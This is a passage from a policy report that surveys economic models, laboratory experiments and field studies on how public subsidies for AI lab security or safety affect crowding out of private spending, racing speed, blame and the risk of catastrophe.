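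By contrast, a large enough subsidy for only one lab can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder likes, provided that a disaster would hurt the labs. The other labs can no longer compete, so the subsidized lab can use its cheap computing power for safety. A smaller subsidy may increase the risk because the labs are still racing. The result for a large subsidy also depends on the prize having a fixed value. If a better AI is worth more even without competitors, the dominant lab still has a reason to pursue performance.

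The effect of a moderate subsidy also depends on which lab receives it. In one set of examples, one lab is twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and the subsidy halves the price of computing. Subsidizing the more productive lab is best when θ is moderately high, because it reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. When θ is very high, it is best to subsidize neither lab. Helping the lab that takes safety more seriously can also backfire, since its rival may cut corners on safety to keep up.

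Jensen and colleagues tested these claims by solving the model on a computer for many combinations of parameters, so the claims are regularities rather than theorems. The claims are most relevant to the government-owned data centers that Nevo proposes. Such a facility would supply both computing power and protection, so if the government charged labs less than cost, it would subsidize performance as well as security.

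### Cheaper safety alone

Most security support would lower the price of protection without changing the price of performance. Jensen and colleagues do not work out that case. The derivation below, which is original to this report, extends their equations to two identical labs, with a price r_s for safety and a separate price r_p for performance.

In equilibrium each lab has a one-half chance of winning and buys each kind of work until the last unit is worth exactly its price. This gives two conditions:

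r_s·X_s = ασ(1/2 + d)/(1 + s)

r_p·X_p = σβ[1/4 − θ(1/2 + d)/(1 + s)]

The left sides are the lab's spending on safety and its spending on performance. The term 1/2 + d is the value to the lab of avoiding a disaster, which is a half share of the prize plus the loss the lab escapes. The 1/4 comes from how much extra performance raises the lab's chance of beating an equal rival. The subtracted term is the harm that extra performance does to the lab's own safety.

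With two identical labs, σ equals [s/(1 + s)]². As long as θ is not negative, any change that makes the labs safer by raising s therefore also raises their spending on performance. This happens because the prize is more likely to survive, which makes it more worth winning, and because extra performance does less harm.

The remaining question is whether the harder race can cancel the improvement in safety. When s rises by 1 percent, the safety bill changes by (2 − s)/(1 + s) percent and the performance bill rises by some positive percentage, η. Substituting both into the equation for s gives the effect of a small cut in the price of safety:

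percentage rise in s per 1 percent cut in r_s = α / [1 − α(2 − s)/(1 + s) + θβη]

Since (2 − s)/(1 + s) is less than 2, the denominator is positive whenever α is at most 1/2, and cheaper safety then raises s. Performance spending rises too, so the labs must buy more safety work to reach the higher s. If α is between 1/2 and 1, the result still holds as long as s is at least 1/2. When both prices fall together, the numerator becomes α − θβ, which reproduces the θ > α/β result.

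In a hypothetical example, winning is worth $100 billion and a disaster costs each lab $50 billion. The parameters α and β are both 0.5, θ is 1.5, and A has the value that makes the risk of disaster 19 percent without a subsidy.

| Subsidy | Lab's own safety bill | Lab's own performance bill | Public cost per lab | Computing power used for performance | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
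| None | $4.05 billion | $4.05 billion | – | 100 | 19.0% |
| Half-price computing for both uses | $4.24 billion | $3.62 billion | $7.86 billion | 179 | 20.1% |
| Half-price safety only | $3.65 billion | $4.94 billion | $3.65 billion | 122 | 16.8% |

The safety-only subsidy costs less than half as much as the general one and lowers the risk instead of raising it. Each lab receives $3.65 billion and cuts its own safety spending by $0.4 billion, so crowding out is about 11 percent. Labs also spend 22 percent more on performance. If they had bought the same extra safety work without increasing performance spending, the risk would have fallen to 14.7 percent, so that increase cancels nearly half of the potential reduction in risk.

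Relabeled spending does more harm here than with the security grant. When a lab books performance work as safety work, the safety subsidy becomes a general subsidy, which makes a disaster more likely. In his own summary of the paper, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing prices is not an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks discounts for labs that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

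### When better performance costs nothing extra

In some more pessimistic models, safer technology does not lower the risk at all. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues 2022) presents one such model as an interactive tool. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, describes a breakthrough that makes AI safer at every level of performance. Companies respond by deploying more capable and more dangerous systems to beat their rivals, which can cancel the whole benefit.

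The cancellation stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further improvements in performance become too expensive. Companies at the boundary cannot respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, so the risk falls. A safety improvement may therefore achieve nothing until it is large enough to push companies to the boundary, after which any further improvement reduces the risk. Careless companies are probably at the boundary already, so safety improvements help most in their case. An improvement could also increase the total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this very unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions.

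Even a single lab with no competitors can behave this way. In *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a lab then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. The lab does no safety work itself, so there is nothing to crowd out. Its expected utility is

exp(−C/S) · (k + C)

The first factor is the chance of survival. The constant k measures how much better the lab considers life without AI than a catastrophe. The lab's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. If k and S are both 1, the lab deploys nothing and survival is certain. If S rises to 2, the lab deploys a system with a 61 percent chance of survival, and if S rises to 4, the chance falls to 47 percent. Safety work makes catastrophe more likely here because it makes deployment worthwhile.

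But if the lab cannot raise C above 3, further safety work raises survival to 74 percent when S reaches 10. Airplanes probably followed this pattern. Early safety improvements led to more crashes in total, because almost nobody would have flown if airplanes had stayed as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first prototypes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots had little to gain from flying recklessly.

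These results differ from the safety-only subsidy result because the models make different assumptions about what extra performance costs. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, a lab must buy more computing power to get more performance, and each further purchase improves performance by less. This limits how much of the safety gain the lab trades for more performance. In the tradeoff model and the one-lab model, the lab gets more performance by accepting more danger, until it reaches a limit. Jensen and colleagues themselves distinguish between performance that comes from investment and performance that comes from a choice about use, such as letting a self-driving car operate on city streets as well as highways.

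Training a much larger model is a major investment, so better security should lead labs to take only enough extra risk to offset part of the gain. Putting an existing model in more data centers, or giving more employees access to its weights, costs far less. If a lab had avoided those steps for fear of theft, better security might lead it to take them until the risk was almost as high as before. A funder that wants to keep the gain would therefore do better to monitor how labs handle finished models than to monitor only their training budgets.

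### Labs with limited resources

A subsidy can free only money that a lab would otherwise have spent on security, so subsidizing SL3 or SL4 would probably free more than subsidizing SL5. Ladish guessed that SL5 might cost a third of a lab's budget. A lab that had planned to spend that much would have 50% more for everything else if the government paid instead.

A lab that saves money on security may not spend it on more computing power. In the model by Jensen and colleagues, labs can already afford all the computing power they consider worth its price, so a gift of cash would not change their choices. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, assume instead that firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks.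 In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner.

Faster arrival does not always mean greater danger, however. The effect of extra resources on the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives reverses at a critical number of firms. Below that number, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Extra resources can then lower the risk because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Above the critical number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value for firms. Dziuda explains in the article that they race anyway because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win.

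If a lab is short of money, a security grant that replaces its own spending acts like an increase in its resources. The grant would then speed up AGI, but it could still make AGI safer if there were few enough competitors. There are only a handful of frontier labs, but nobody knows whether that is few enough. Dziuda suggests combining support for firms with policies that limit how many compete. A program open to every company that calls itself a frontier lab might instead keep weaker competitors in the race.

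### Whether labs wait for protection

Meeting a security requirement sooner speeds up a lab's release only if the lab would have waited to meet the requirement. Suppose a lab can finish a model in 18 months, but its own policy forbids release until its security is ready, which will take 30 months. Public help that makes the security ready in 20 months brings the release forward by 10 months. If the lab would have broken its policy and released the model after 18 months, the help makes the release safer but no earlier.

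Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when competing firms would wait. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and how prepared institutions are, advances at a fixed speed g < 1. If the more advanced firm moves above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's progress raises its own profits at rate a and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate b.

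The simplest case has the same yearly risk, λ, at any distance above the threshold. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace, which means advancing together along the threshold. The outcome depends on two cutoffs:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(a − b), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, either can be an equilibrium, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
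- If λ is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs because a firm that paces then gives up less growth. Suppose that, at full speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent, and that the risk of disaster is 4.5 percent a year. If safety advances at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent, so the firms race. If safety advances at 80 percent of full speed, the cutoffs are 2 and 4 percent, so the firms pace and development slows by a fifth. When the risk instead grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances at almost full speed.

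Firms that were already pacing speed up instead. With a risk of 7 percent a year, pacing is an equilibrium in both cases, and these firms go from 50 to 80 percent of full speed. They stay on the threshold throughout and run no extra risk. If security is what labs are waiting for, a public program could therefore speed up cautious labs and slow down reckless ones, so speed alone would be a poor measure of whether the program had done harm. In the model, both firms have the same threshold, but a real program might improve security at only one lab.

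Secrecy makes waiting harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm's internal progress becomes visible only after a delay. If the delay is one year, a firm that secretly switches from pacing at half speed to full speed can gain half a year's worth of full-speed progress in that time. Fudenberg and Koh find that in a middle range of risk, firms keep pacing only if the delay is short enough. An isolated SL5 facility might lengthen the delay, since rivals and the public would see less of what happened inside. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an outside evaluator who works inside the lab and reports its progress. A funder could require this without giving anyone access to the weights.

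### The value of a lead

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much the prize for being first contributes to racing. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches a given level of capability. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out what all three stood to gain.

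In the baseline scenario, the three racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule that set the same research share for every lab to maximize their joint gain would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6 percent.

The difference comes from how each lab weighs delay. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

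N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. In the baseline this hurdle is 8.3 percent a month, and 7.5 percentage points of it come from the contest for the prize. Under a common rule the hurdle is only the discount rate, 0.25 percent, because no lab gains a head start when they all move together.

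Better security could raise the hurdle by protecting the prize. Gan does not model theft, but the formula allows a rough calculation. If there were a 20 percent chance that a foreign state would steal the winner's model and make the prize worthless, the expected prize would shrink by a fifth, π would fall from 50 to about 44 percent, and the hurdle would fall to 7.4 percent a month. Judging from the cases Gan reports, the labs would put about a third of their computing power into capability research and take around 20 months. Perfect security would bring that back to 18 months.

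The effect is larger if security also makes a head start last longer. Doubling κ pushes the labs' research to 95 percent, the most the model allows, and shortens the takeoff period to 14.6 months. Halving κ lengthens it to 29.4 months. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead and all would slow to the coordinated pace. Theft by a foreign state has less of this effect, because it gives only that state a copy and leaves each lab's lead over its domestic rivals mostly intact. The speedup from security therefore depends on whether labs care more about beating one another or the country that steals from them.

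These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that the labs would race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot show that labs do race this fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent. This drop is much smaller in percentage points, and the contest for the prize explains less of it.

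### Audits without a speed limit

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. Each company promises internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development.

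In the model, such audits do not slow the race because they do not affect any term in the formula for the hurdle. A lab with excellent controls still gains as much from arriving a month early. The audits might lead labs to do more safety work, so Gan tests raising safety's share of every lab's computing power from 5 to 25 percent. The risk of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. Meanwhile, the labs raise capability research to 75 percent of their computing power, which by the model's formula shortens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 16.

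That case exaggerates the speedup because labs in the model get no revenue from customers during the takeoff period, so they can put all their remaining computing power into research. A real lab would probably keep some of it for paying users. A second test, which makes safety research more productive, gives a milder result. With a 25 percent increase in productivity, the risk would fall to 63 percent if the labs kept the same pace, but they speed up and it falls only to 66 percent. In that case and the more favorable ones Gan tried, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

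Public money for security has the same weakness as the audits if it leaves labs free to choose their speed. A pledge by one lab to slow down would not fix this. When one lab adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A separate RAND race model also suggests that incentives will favor faster development until there are ways to coordinate. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about commitments by single firms. In their model, rivals should slow down if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and a slower pace. In both models the commitment must be binding, so a subsidy would not be enough if a lab could accept it and still race ahead.

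### Rivals that fall further behind

Better security could also weaken the competition that drives the race. Suppose one of Gan's three labs depends entirely on stolen models and drops out once it can no longer steal. With two labs left, the research share falls from 50 to 11 percent and the takeoff period lengthens from 18 to 27.7 months. This 9.7-month change is much larger than the two-month change from a 20 percent chance of theft in the calculation above. But it requires the rival to drop out completely, which a large country with its own chips, data and engineers is unlikely to do.

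A rival that falls behind and stays in the race may become more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models two states that compete to deploy a risky technology. In each period, a state can deploy the technology or wait until it understands it better. Each state's knowledge grows partly by chance, so the state that is behind may catch up.

If the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard has little hope of winning, the laggard does not gamble, and the shared risk is lower than in a close race. If the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it sees no other way to win. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up. Stafford and colleagues compare this to the end of a running race, where runners far behind give up and those a little way behind may be tempted to cheat. The leader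 may take more risks in response.

Security that stops a hostile state from stealing models could therefore either ease the race or make it more reckless. A state that would be years behind without stolen models would probably have too little chance of winning to justify taking risks. One that would be only months behind might release its own systems before they were safe, or spend more on developing them quickly. So protecting the leading lab is more likely to ease the race when its lead is already large.

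## Laboratory experiments on giving, blame and racing

The models so far assume that a lab works out its best response to public money and then follows it. Experimenters have studied how people respond in comparable situations, including gifts to a fund that already receives compulsory contributions, unfair decisions that one person delegates to another, and a simulated race between two technology companies. The subjects are mostly students playing for a few dollars, and none of them runs a security budget in the experiments.

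### Giving on top of a compulsory contribution

In the standard theory of charity, donors care only about the total a charity receives, so when a government taxes them to fund that charity, they cut their gifts by the amount of the tax (full crowding out).

Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, designed a game to give this prediction its best chance of holding. Students in groups of three each had seven tokens a round, which they could keep or put into a common fund that benefited all three. If a student's two partners each put in three tokens, the student earned the most, 61 cents, by also putting in three. If all three students each put in six, they earned 109 cents each, but any one of them could have earned 210 cents by putting in nothing instead. Purely selfish students should therefore settle at three tokens each.

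For some groups, the payoff table already counted two tokens from each student as given to the fund, as if collected by a tax. Students who cared only about their own payoff would be expected to add one token with the tax and three without it. On average, students gave 2.78 tokens without the tax and added 1.35 with it. The two compulsory tokens therefore reduced voluntary giving by 1.43 tokens, a crowding-out rate of 71.5 percent. The experiment had 108 students, 72 of them in these two conditions.

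Nearly half of the extra giving probably arose because the tax made it impossible to give only zero or one token. About 16 percent of the untaxed choices were that low, and raising just those to two tokens would have added about 0.25 tokens to the average. The whole increase in the fund was 0.57 tokens per student. The $300 million grant in the earlier worked example similarly raised total security because it was more than the lab would have spent by itself.

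Crowding out also depended on whether the students expected to meet again. They changed partners every four rounds, and crowding out was 84 percent in the last round before a change, compared with about 67 percent in the other rounds. A lab might likewise cut its own security spending more in the final year of a program than while it hopes for a renewal.

Sutter and Weck-Hannemann, in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated Andreoni's conditions and found almost complete crowding out when the experimenters imposed the tax. The 71.5 percent figure is therefore not stable, even in the same game.

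A weakness of Andreoni's game is that students had to guess what their partners would do. Bolton and Katok (1998), in *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis*, removed the guessing by letting one student divide $20 with another who had no say. Some donors started with $18 and the recipient with $2. Others started with $15 and the recipient with $5, as if the experimenters had already transferred $3. Donors in the second group gave less, which offset 73.7 percent of the transfer. With 115 decisions, Bolton and Katok could only just distinguish this partial crowding out from full crowding out.

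Many donors gave exactly enough to leave both students with $10, which meant $8 in one version and $5 in the other, so they offset the $3 completely. The incomplete crowding out came from donors without such a target. A lab that aims for a fixed standard such as SL3 might act like the donors with a target, and pay only for what the grant doesn't cover.

Eckel, Grossman and Johnston (2005) used the same starting amounts, but the recipient was a charity that the student picked from a list. Some students learned only how much they and the charity started with. Others learned that a tax on their own money had paid the charity's share. Crowding out was close to zero with the first wording and close to complete with the second. The students had the same money and options in both cases, so the difference came from whether they noticed the tax.

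A frontier lab would know about a federal grant, since it would have to apply for the money and account for it, so the result with the explicit wording is more relevant. Andreoni, however, found no such effect from wording. When he told 18 students outright that they had to put in at least two tokens, the average total was 3.35 tokens, the same as with the hidden tax. But wording also mattered in Bolton and Katok's experiment, where the instructions described a task of distributing money. Students were much more generous than in an earlier experiment that described a game between two players.

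The usual explanation for incomplete crowding out is "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from giving regardless of what the gift achieves. Crumpler and Grossman isolated this effect in *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving* by cutting the experimenter's donation to a charity by a dollar for every dollar a participant gave, so that the charity always received the same amount. Participants still gave away about 20 percent of their money on average. A company has much less reason to pay for security that leaves its models no safer, unless customers or employees give it credit for the effort. Without warm glow, crowding out among labs could be closer to full than it was among students.

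Field studies of charities find less crowding out than laboratory experiments do, with the estimates Andreoni cites ranging from 5 to 28 percent. He suggests that social pressure, sympathy and political commitment keep people giving outside the laboratory. Those motives are also weaker when a company sets its security budget.

The expectation of public money may reduce private spending. *Crowding Out in Public Goods with a Provision Point Technology* describes an experiment in which people made voluntary contributions toward a funding target for a shared project. If contributions fell short, the project was cancelled and contributors got refunds in one version, while in the other the government financed the project with compulsory taxes. People contributed less when they knew the government would step in. Labs that expect Washington to eventually build SL5 facilities might similarly postpone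 their own work on SL5. This is a reason for a funder to announce early what it will not pay for.

### Punishment after a handover

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting people pay to punish one another. Their main experiment had 144 students in groups of four. The first player could split 20 points equally, five each, or unfairly, with nine each for the first and second players and one each for the two receivers. The first player could also hand this choice to the second player, who then had to make it. Afterward, one receiver could give up a point to take up to seven points from the others. A point was worth about $2.40.

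The table shows the average number of points that receivers took away after an unfair split. The last row comes from a separate group of 132 students, where the first player could let a die make the decision instead of a person.

| Who or what chose the unfair split | Taken from the first player | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| Second player, after a handover | 1.31 | 3.96 |
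| Die, after a handover | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Handing the decision to another person cut the first player's punishment by about 69 percent. The total punishment for the two players hardly changed, at 5.02 points without a handover and 5.27 with one, so most of the blame had moved to the second player. Leaving the decision to a die cut the first player's punishment by only 36 percent, from the 4.64 points lost by first players in the die group who chose the unfair split themselves. A lab may therefore escape more blame if it can point to a government agency than if it can point only to bad luck.

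The first players seem to have anticipated this. When nobody could punish, 17 percent handed over the decision, compared with 56 percent when receivers could. When another 96 students played the game ten times, receivers kept sparing the first player, and the handover rate rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

The evidence that people take less care once they can pass on the blame is weaker. When punishment was possible, 38 percent of groups ended up with the unfair split if the first player could not hand over the choice, compared with 39 percent if they could. First players used the handover to protect themselves, but the receivers were no worse off because most second players chose the fair split. These figures come from only 32 and 36 groups, so they do not rule out a moderate effect.

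Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility, in which each player's share of the blame equals that player's share of the total increase in the probability of the bad outcome. Suppose people put the chance of a theft from a lab at 2 percent. The lab skips its staff checks, which raises the chance to 5 percent, and then a federal guard lets a spy in, which raises it to 100 percent. Leaving the spy aside, the lab added 3 percentage points and the guard added 95, so the lab bears only about 3 percent of the blame. If people judge this way, a careless lab receives little blame whenever a government employee makes the final mistake.

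If receivers had correctly predicted how the players would choose, the first player's share of the blame after a handover would have been about 2 percent under the measure, but receivers actually assigned about 25 percent. The measure still predicted punishment better than rival explanations based on unequal payoffs or bad intentions.

Other experimenters found that punishment shifts to the second player even when that player can choose only between two unfair splits. A government agency could therefore take the blame for a breach it had little power to prevent. In a 2011 experiment by Coffman, which Bartling and Fischbacher describe, observers could punish only the first player, but they still punished that player less when the money came through an intermediary.

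Garofalo and Rott's *Shifting blame* found the opposite when a spokesperson only announced someone else's decision. Receivers punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily, partly because of how the spokesperson delivered the news. A lab that keeps control of its security but lets an official explain a breach might therefore be punished more than if it explained the breach itself.

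The form of public support therefore matters. A government-owned data center transfers decisions about access and guards to the government, so it resembles the handover in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. A cash grant transfers no decisions, so these experiments give little reason to think that a grant alone would protect a lab from blame.

### A simulated AI race

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players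 shared the prize.

Unsafe development put a player's earnings at risk only if the player won or tied. A winning or tied player who had played unsafe in every round faced the maximum risk of losing all earnings from the race, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Playing unsafe in half the rounds halved that risk.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. Instead, the 338 participants in the analysis played safe about equally often. From the second round on, 55.8 percent of choices were unsafe at a maximum risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent at 90 percent. People's appetite for gambling, measured in a separate test, did not predict unsafe play either.

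The comparison with the 10 percent group is less reliable. Its members played unsafe 64.0 percent of the time, about 8 percentage points more than the others. But Fernández Domingos and Han recruited this group only after seeing the first results, and 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. After adjustment for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

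A rival's previous choice predicted behavior better. After a rival's unsafe choice, the odds that a player chose unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on what else the analysis held constant. When the analysis accounted for differences between pairs in their overall level of unsafe play, the ratio fell to about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against interpreting it as causal.

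The evidence that falling behind leads players to play unsafe is thinner than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of unsafe play by about a third in one version of the analysis, but the effect was not significant in another version that left out the player's first move. Among players who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, however, those further ahead were somewhat more likely to play unsafe again. This is weak support for the idea from the race models that a rival cut off from stolen AI models would take more risks to catch up.

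### What the race implies about private costs

Lowering the maximum risk in the race is comparable to giving a lab a backstop or letting it shift blame to the government. Taken at face value, the results suggest that removing a third of a large private cost changes little, but removing nearly all of it may increase risk-taking somewhat. They also suggest watching the other labs, because one lab's carelessness may spread to its rivals.

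But finding no difference between 60 and 90 percent does not prove that private costs are irrelevant, partly because the experiment was small. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way, and the real margin is wider because the two players in a pair influenced each other. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 5 points.

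The payoffs are another reason. The table gives a player's expected earnings, in units of 2 pence, when both players stick to one choice throughout.

| Player | Rival | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | Always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe | Always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe | Always unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always unsafe | Always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

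At 10 percent, unsafe play pays better whatever the rival does. At both 60 and 90 percent, the better reply is to match the rival. The higher risk costs an unsafe player a great deal, but it does not change which choice is better, because a safe player who loses the race gets almost nothing anyway. A cost can matter very much and still have no visible effect between two points on the same side of a threshold. (If players can also copy the rival's last move, the model that Fernández Domingos and Han use does predict more safe play at 90 percent, so this cannot be the whole explanation.)

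Players also seem to have followed their payoffs only loosely. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a model in which people copy more successful strategies. In the best fit, a player who sees another strategy earn 50 units more than his own has a 62 percent chance of adopting it, compared with 50 percent if he ignored payoffs. A company with analysts and lawyers would probably respond more strongly to a change in its expected losses.

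The experiment also did not test the main form of support. Grants and in-kind help make protection cheaper, but the experimenters changed only the penalty for going without it. Safe development always slowed a player by half a step and reduced their immediate income. The experiment therefore provides no data on whether people would race harder if safety cost less, which is the question Jensen and colleagues' equations address.

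### From students to companies

Bolton and Katok's students earned about $10 each, and Andreoni's about $13. Being generous or inattentive cost them little. A lab with a $200 million grant has good reason to work out how much of its own budget it could redirect, so the students' behavior probably understates crowding out at labs.

The source of the money, however, may reduce crowding out. In the giving experiments, subjects paid the compulsory contribution themselves, so cutting their voluntary giving only restored their original position. A security grant comes from taxpayers and makes the lab richer. If the lab is short of cash, it might spend part of that gain on more security.

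A student also decides alone and keeps the proceeds. In a company, the head of security who wins a federal grant will want to add it to the existing budget, while the finance director will want to cut the company's own security spending by the same amount. The board may care most about what investors or a court would say after a theft. Researchers cannot predict who would prevail from experiments with single decision makers. They could imitate a company more closely by giving one player the security budget and another the responsibility for profit, and requiring them to agree.

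The findings on blame carry over better than the others, at least for the people who do the blaming. Jurors, customers and legislators are individuals, like the students, and may well share their instinct to punish whoever made the last decision. But they will know less about who was responsible. The receivers in Zurich saw exactly who had chosen the split. After a real theft, the lab and the agency would each have reason to blame the other, and much of the evidence would be secret.

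Of these experiments, the race least resembles the real situation it models. In the experiment, two strangers who cannot talk to each other play for about ten rounds, and unsafe play harms only the player who chose it. In reality, several frontier labs compete over years, a theft from one can harm all of them, and their executives can propose a slowdown to one another or ask the government to impose one.

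## Field studies of grants: how recipients changed their own spending

Economists have studied for decades how companies, states and cities change their own spending after receiving public grants. These recipients have far more at stake than students in an experiment. Estimates range from full crowding out to recipients spending more of their own money because of the grant. The grants paid for research, roads and police officers, so the lessons for AI labs depend on why some recipients cut back and others did not.

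### Why funded and unfunded recipients are hard to compare

Suppose two companies each spend $200 million a year on security. One decides to raise this to $300 million, then applies for a $50 million grant and wins it. It still spends $300 million in total, but only $250 million of that is its own money, so the grant has displaced $50 million of private spending, which is full crowding out. The other company doesn't apply and stays at $200 million. A researcher who compares the two sees that the funded company's own spending rose by $50 million while the other's stayed flat, and may wrongly conclude that the grant drew in private money.

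A study can also overstate crowding out if the program favors applicants in financial trouble, because their spending may fall for reasons unrelated to the grant.

In the case of Boston's Big Dig, the state's desire for a highway tunnel drove up both its federal grants and highway spending. *The Flypaper Effect Unstuck* (Knight 2000) recounts that the governor's administration planned in 1983 to move a decaying elevated highway underground, and that Thomas O'Neill, a Massachusetts congressman and Speaker of the House, secured federal money for the project in 1985. Federal highway grants to Massachusetts and highway spending in the state then rose almost in step.

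Researchers get round the problem by looking for grants that went to some recipients and not others for reasons unrelated to their plans:

- Lotteries. If a program has more eligible applicants than money, it can draw the winners at random. Any later difference between winners and losers, beyond what chance would produce, is then due to the grant.
- Score cut-offs. Officials score the applicants and pay from the top down until the money runs out. An applicant just above the line is probably much like one just below it, so the losers show what the winners would have done without the grant. The comparison says little about applicants far from the line.
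- Formula changes. Some grants follow a rule, such as so many dollars per mile of road. When the rule or the data behind it changes, some recipients get more money without having asked for it.

### Research grants to small companies

Studies of the Small Business Innovation Research program (SBIR), through which US agencies fund research at small companies, have produced two well-known and apparently opposite findings. Wallsten (2000) jointly estimated which companies won grants and how the grants changed their budgets. Companies that had more employees and appeared to do more research won more grants, but the grants did not lead them to hire anyone. Each grant dollar replaced a dollar of the company's own research spending. The companies that cut back were young, publicly traded technology firms, so they could raise money without the government.

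An article in *Regulation*, a magazine of the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests how a program can produce this result. Officials want successes to point to, so they may choose the most commercially promising proposals, which are the ones companies are most inclined to fund themselves. Officials then have many successful products to show, but most of them would have existed without the program.

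Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) had better data for a comparison because the Department of Energy ranks its SBIR applicants. Winning an early-stage award roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from 10 to 19 percent according to an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014). The awards also led to more patents and revenue, and they helped most where companies had trouble raising money. Howell doubts that investors simply took the award as a sign of quality. Her view is supported by evidence from a similar European program, in which companies that received an official seal of quality but no money did not improve.

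In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell reports that the larger second-round grants did much less than the first-round grants, with no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents. Almost 40 percent of first-round winners had not applied for the second round, which left a weaker group of applicants.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wallsten measured what companies spent on research from their own funds, while Howell measured outside investment, which can rise even if a company puts in less of its own money. Howell's method also depends on fewer assumptions, because it compares recipients with rejected applicants. But the difference in recipients may matter as much as the difference in method. A grant lets a company that cannot raise money start a useful project that was waiting for funds,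 while a company that can raise money has probably started such projects already.

### Defense research and company averages

Governments fund defense research mainly to get the results, so it resembles security for AI labs more than programs meant to help small businesses do. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) studied industries across the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, as well as individual French companies. Government research money may flow to industries that are already expanding, so they looked only at the part of it predicted by changes in defense research spending. A country that rearms because of a foreign threat does so regardless of its aircraft makers' prospects. When government funding rose because of defense research, private research spending rose too, which is the opposite of crowding out.

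A defense contract may lead a company to spend more of its own money for at least two reasons. The contract may pay for equipment or skills that make the company's next commercial project cheaper, much as government vetting made the lab's network security more worthwhile in one of the economic examples. The company may also spend its own money to win the next contract. Neither reason would apply if the government simply gave a lab money.

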